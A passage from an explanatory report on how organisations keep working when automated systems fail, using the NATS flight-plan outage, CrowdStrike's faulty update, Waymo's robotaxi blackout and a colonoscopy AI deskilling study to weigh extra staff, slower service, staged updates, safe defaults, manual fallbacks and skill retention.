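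The financial costs and benefits of the extra staff are closer than NATS suggests. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so the staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every seven to nine years. But they would probably prevent only part of the loss, and they would not help if a different system failed.

Calling the right people sooner would have greatly reduced the disruption. NATS engineers first spoke to the manufacturer at 12:39, and the program was back in service less than two hours later. If they had called at 09:00 and the repair had taken as long, they would have finished before the restrictions began at 11:00. That estimate is optimistic, because by 12:39 an engineer had reached the site and NATS had ruled out several causes. But NATS accepts that earlier contact would probably have shortened the failure. The panel also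 recommended having more skilled engineers on site at busy times.

The more decisions the benefit agency in the earlier examples normally reviews, the more people it has available in an emergency. Suppose caseworkers spend 10 minutes reviewing each of 100,000 decisions. If the software fails and they instead decide cases by hand, at 30 minutes each, they can handle a third of the normal number. An agency that reviews only the 10,000 least certain cases needs a tenth as many caseworkers, and they could handle about 3%. Selective review therefore lowers the error total but leaves fewer people to take over when the software fails, unless the agency can bring in trained people from elsewhere.

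### Slower service

An organisation can also reduce the work to an amount its staff can handle. NATS restricted flights, and Waymo had its cars pull over and then returned them to depots in groups. In the robotaxi example, the 17 workers could keep up if the company left no more than about 65 of the 300 cars running during the blackout.

This protects safety, but customers miss flights or have to find another way home. It also has to happen early. Stanford CIS says robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. A team that answers requests strictly in order can waste time on a car that is still blocked. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system to decide which problems to handle first and had given its emergency hotline staff more training. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. In May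 2026, it also supplied more information on rider safety during disruptions at the request of the state regulator's staff (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

### Staged updates

In a staged update, a company sends a change to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the Falcon program, starting with its own computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but it relied on the validator for updates like the one in July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says these updates now also go to one group at a time, and that customers have more control over when they receive them.

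Staging would almost certainly have limited the July failure, because the first computers to receive the update would have crashed immediately. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000 and the first group contains 1,000 computers, there is a 37% chance that none of them will show it. Staging also delays most customers' protection against new attacks.

It also doesn't help when nothing has been updated. NATS's program had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one caused it to stop, and a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights.

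### Safe default actions

Waymo mainly changed the cars' default behaviour. It sent the fleet an update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. In the robotaxi example, if cars in the blackout drove 30 minutes between requests instead of five, about 15 or 16 of the 17 workers would be busy, and the team could only just keep up.

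This solves the staffing problem by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well on their own. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but they include some that remote workers confirmed, and the total does not show how often those workers prevented a mistake.

Stopping is usually safe when one driverless car cannot resolve a situation, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars stop in the same streets. Shutting down the flight-plan program likewise kept one false route from reaching controllers but held up every other plan. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel concluded that the program should have been able to set the problem plan aside and continue. NATS objected that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. A limit might address part of that objection. The program would set aside a single plan but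 shut down if several failed in a row.

Tests in June 2024 showed that the program's 2018 version would have sent the problem plan to staff and continued with the rest. The manufacturer left out the relevant check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS did not know that the check had existed.

### A separate manual method

NATS's manual method worked because the terminals sent data to the controllers' system without passing through the program that had failed. An office has no such method if its emergency instructions are stored on the computers that crashed. A benefit agency could keep a copy of last month's payments on a separate system and repeat them if its main software stopped. Some amounts would be wrong, but most claimants would have money while staff dealt with urgent changes.

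Staff also need training to use the equipment. NATS's second control centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter complete flight plans. The review panel recommended that airlines, airports and NATS regularly rehearse major failures together. Smart Cities Dive reports a similar proposal that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations.

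### Do people keep the skill?

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which Green also draws on, explains why a person who normally watches a machine may be poorly prepared to replace it. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they cannot automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Taking over in an unusual situation requires more skill than routine work, yet the operator has had less practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they rarely need. Someone who has not been running the process also needs time to work out what is happening before acting.

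Bainbridge added that the operators of her day could often cope because they had learned the work before it was automated, and that their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

NATS told the panel that extra engineers on standby might struggle to develop and keep their expertise, because they would not be working on the projects through which its present specialists learn. The panel also expects the people who know the old flight-data systems to have retired by 2030, when NATS plans to replace those systems.

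The best-known recent evidence that AI may weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

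The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so other changes at the same time may have contributed. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

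Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill and searched less carefully only because they were used to a machine searching with them. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without the machine. But the distinction matters little to an organisation whose system has just failed, because it needs people to perform well on the first day.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though she noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. In the benefit agency, each caseworker could decide one case a day without seeing the software's answer. At 30 minutes a case, this would take about 7% of a working day, and the agency could use the results to check the software. This would keep up caseworkers' knowledge of the rules, but managers would have to rehearse with the software switched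 off to learn how many claims the office could handle in an emergency.
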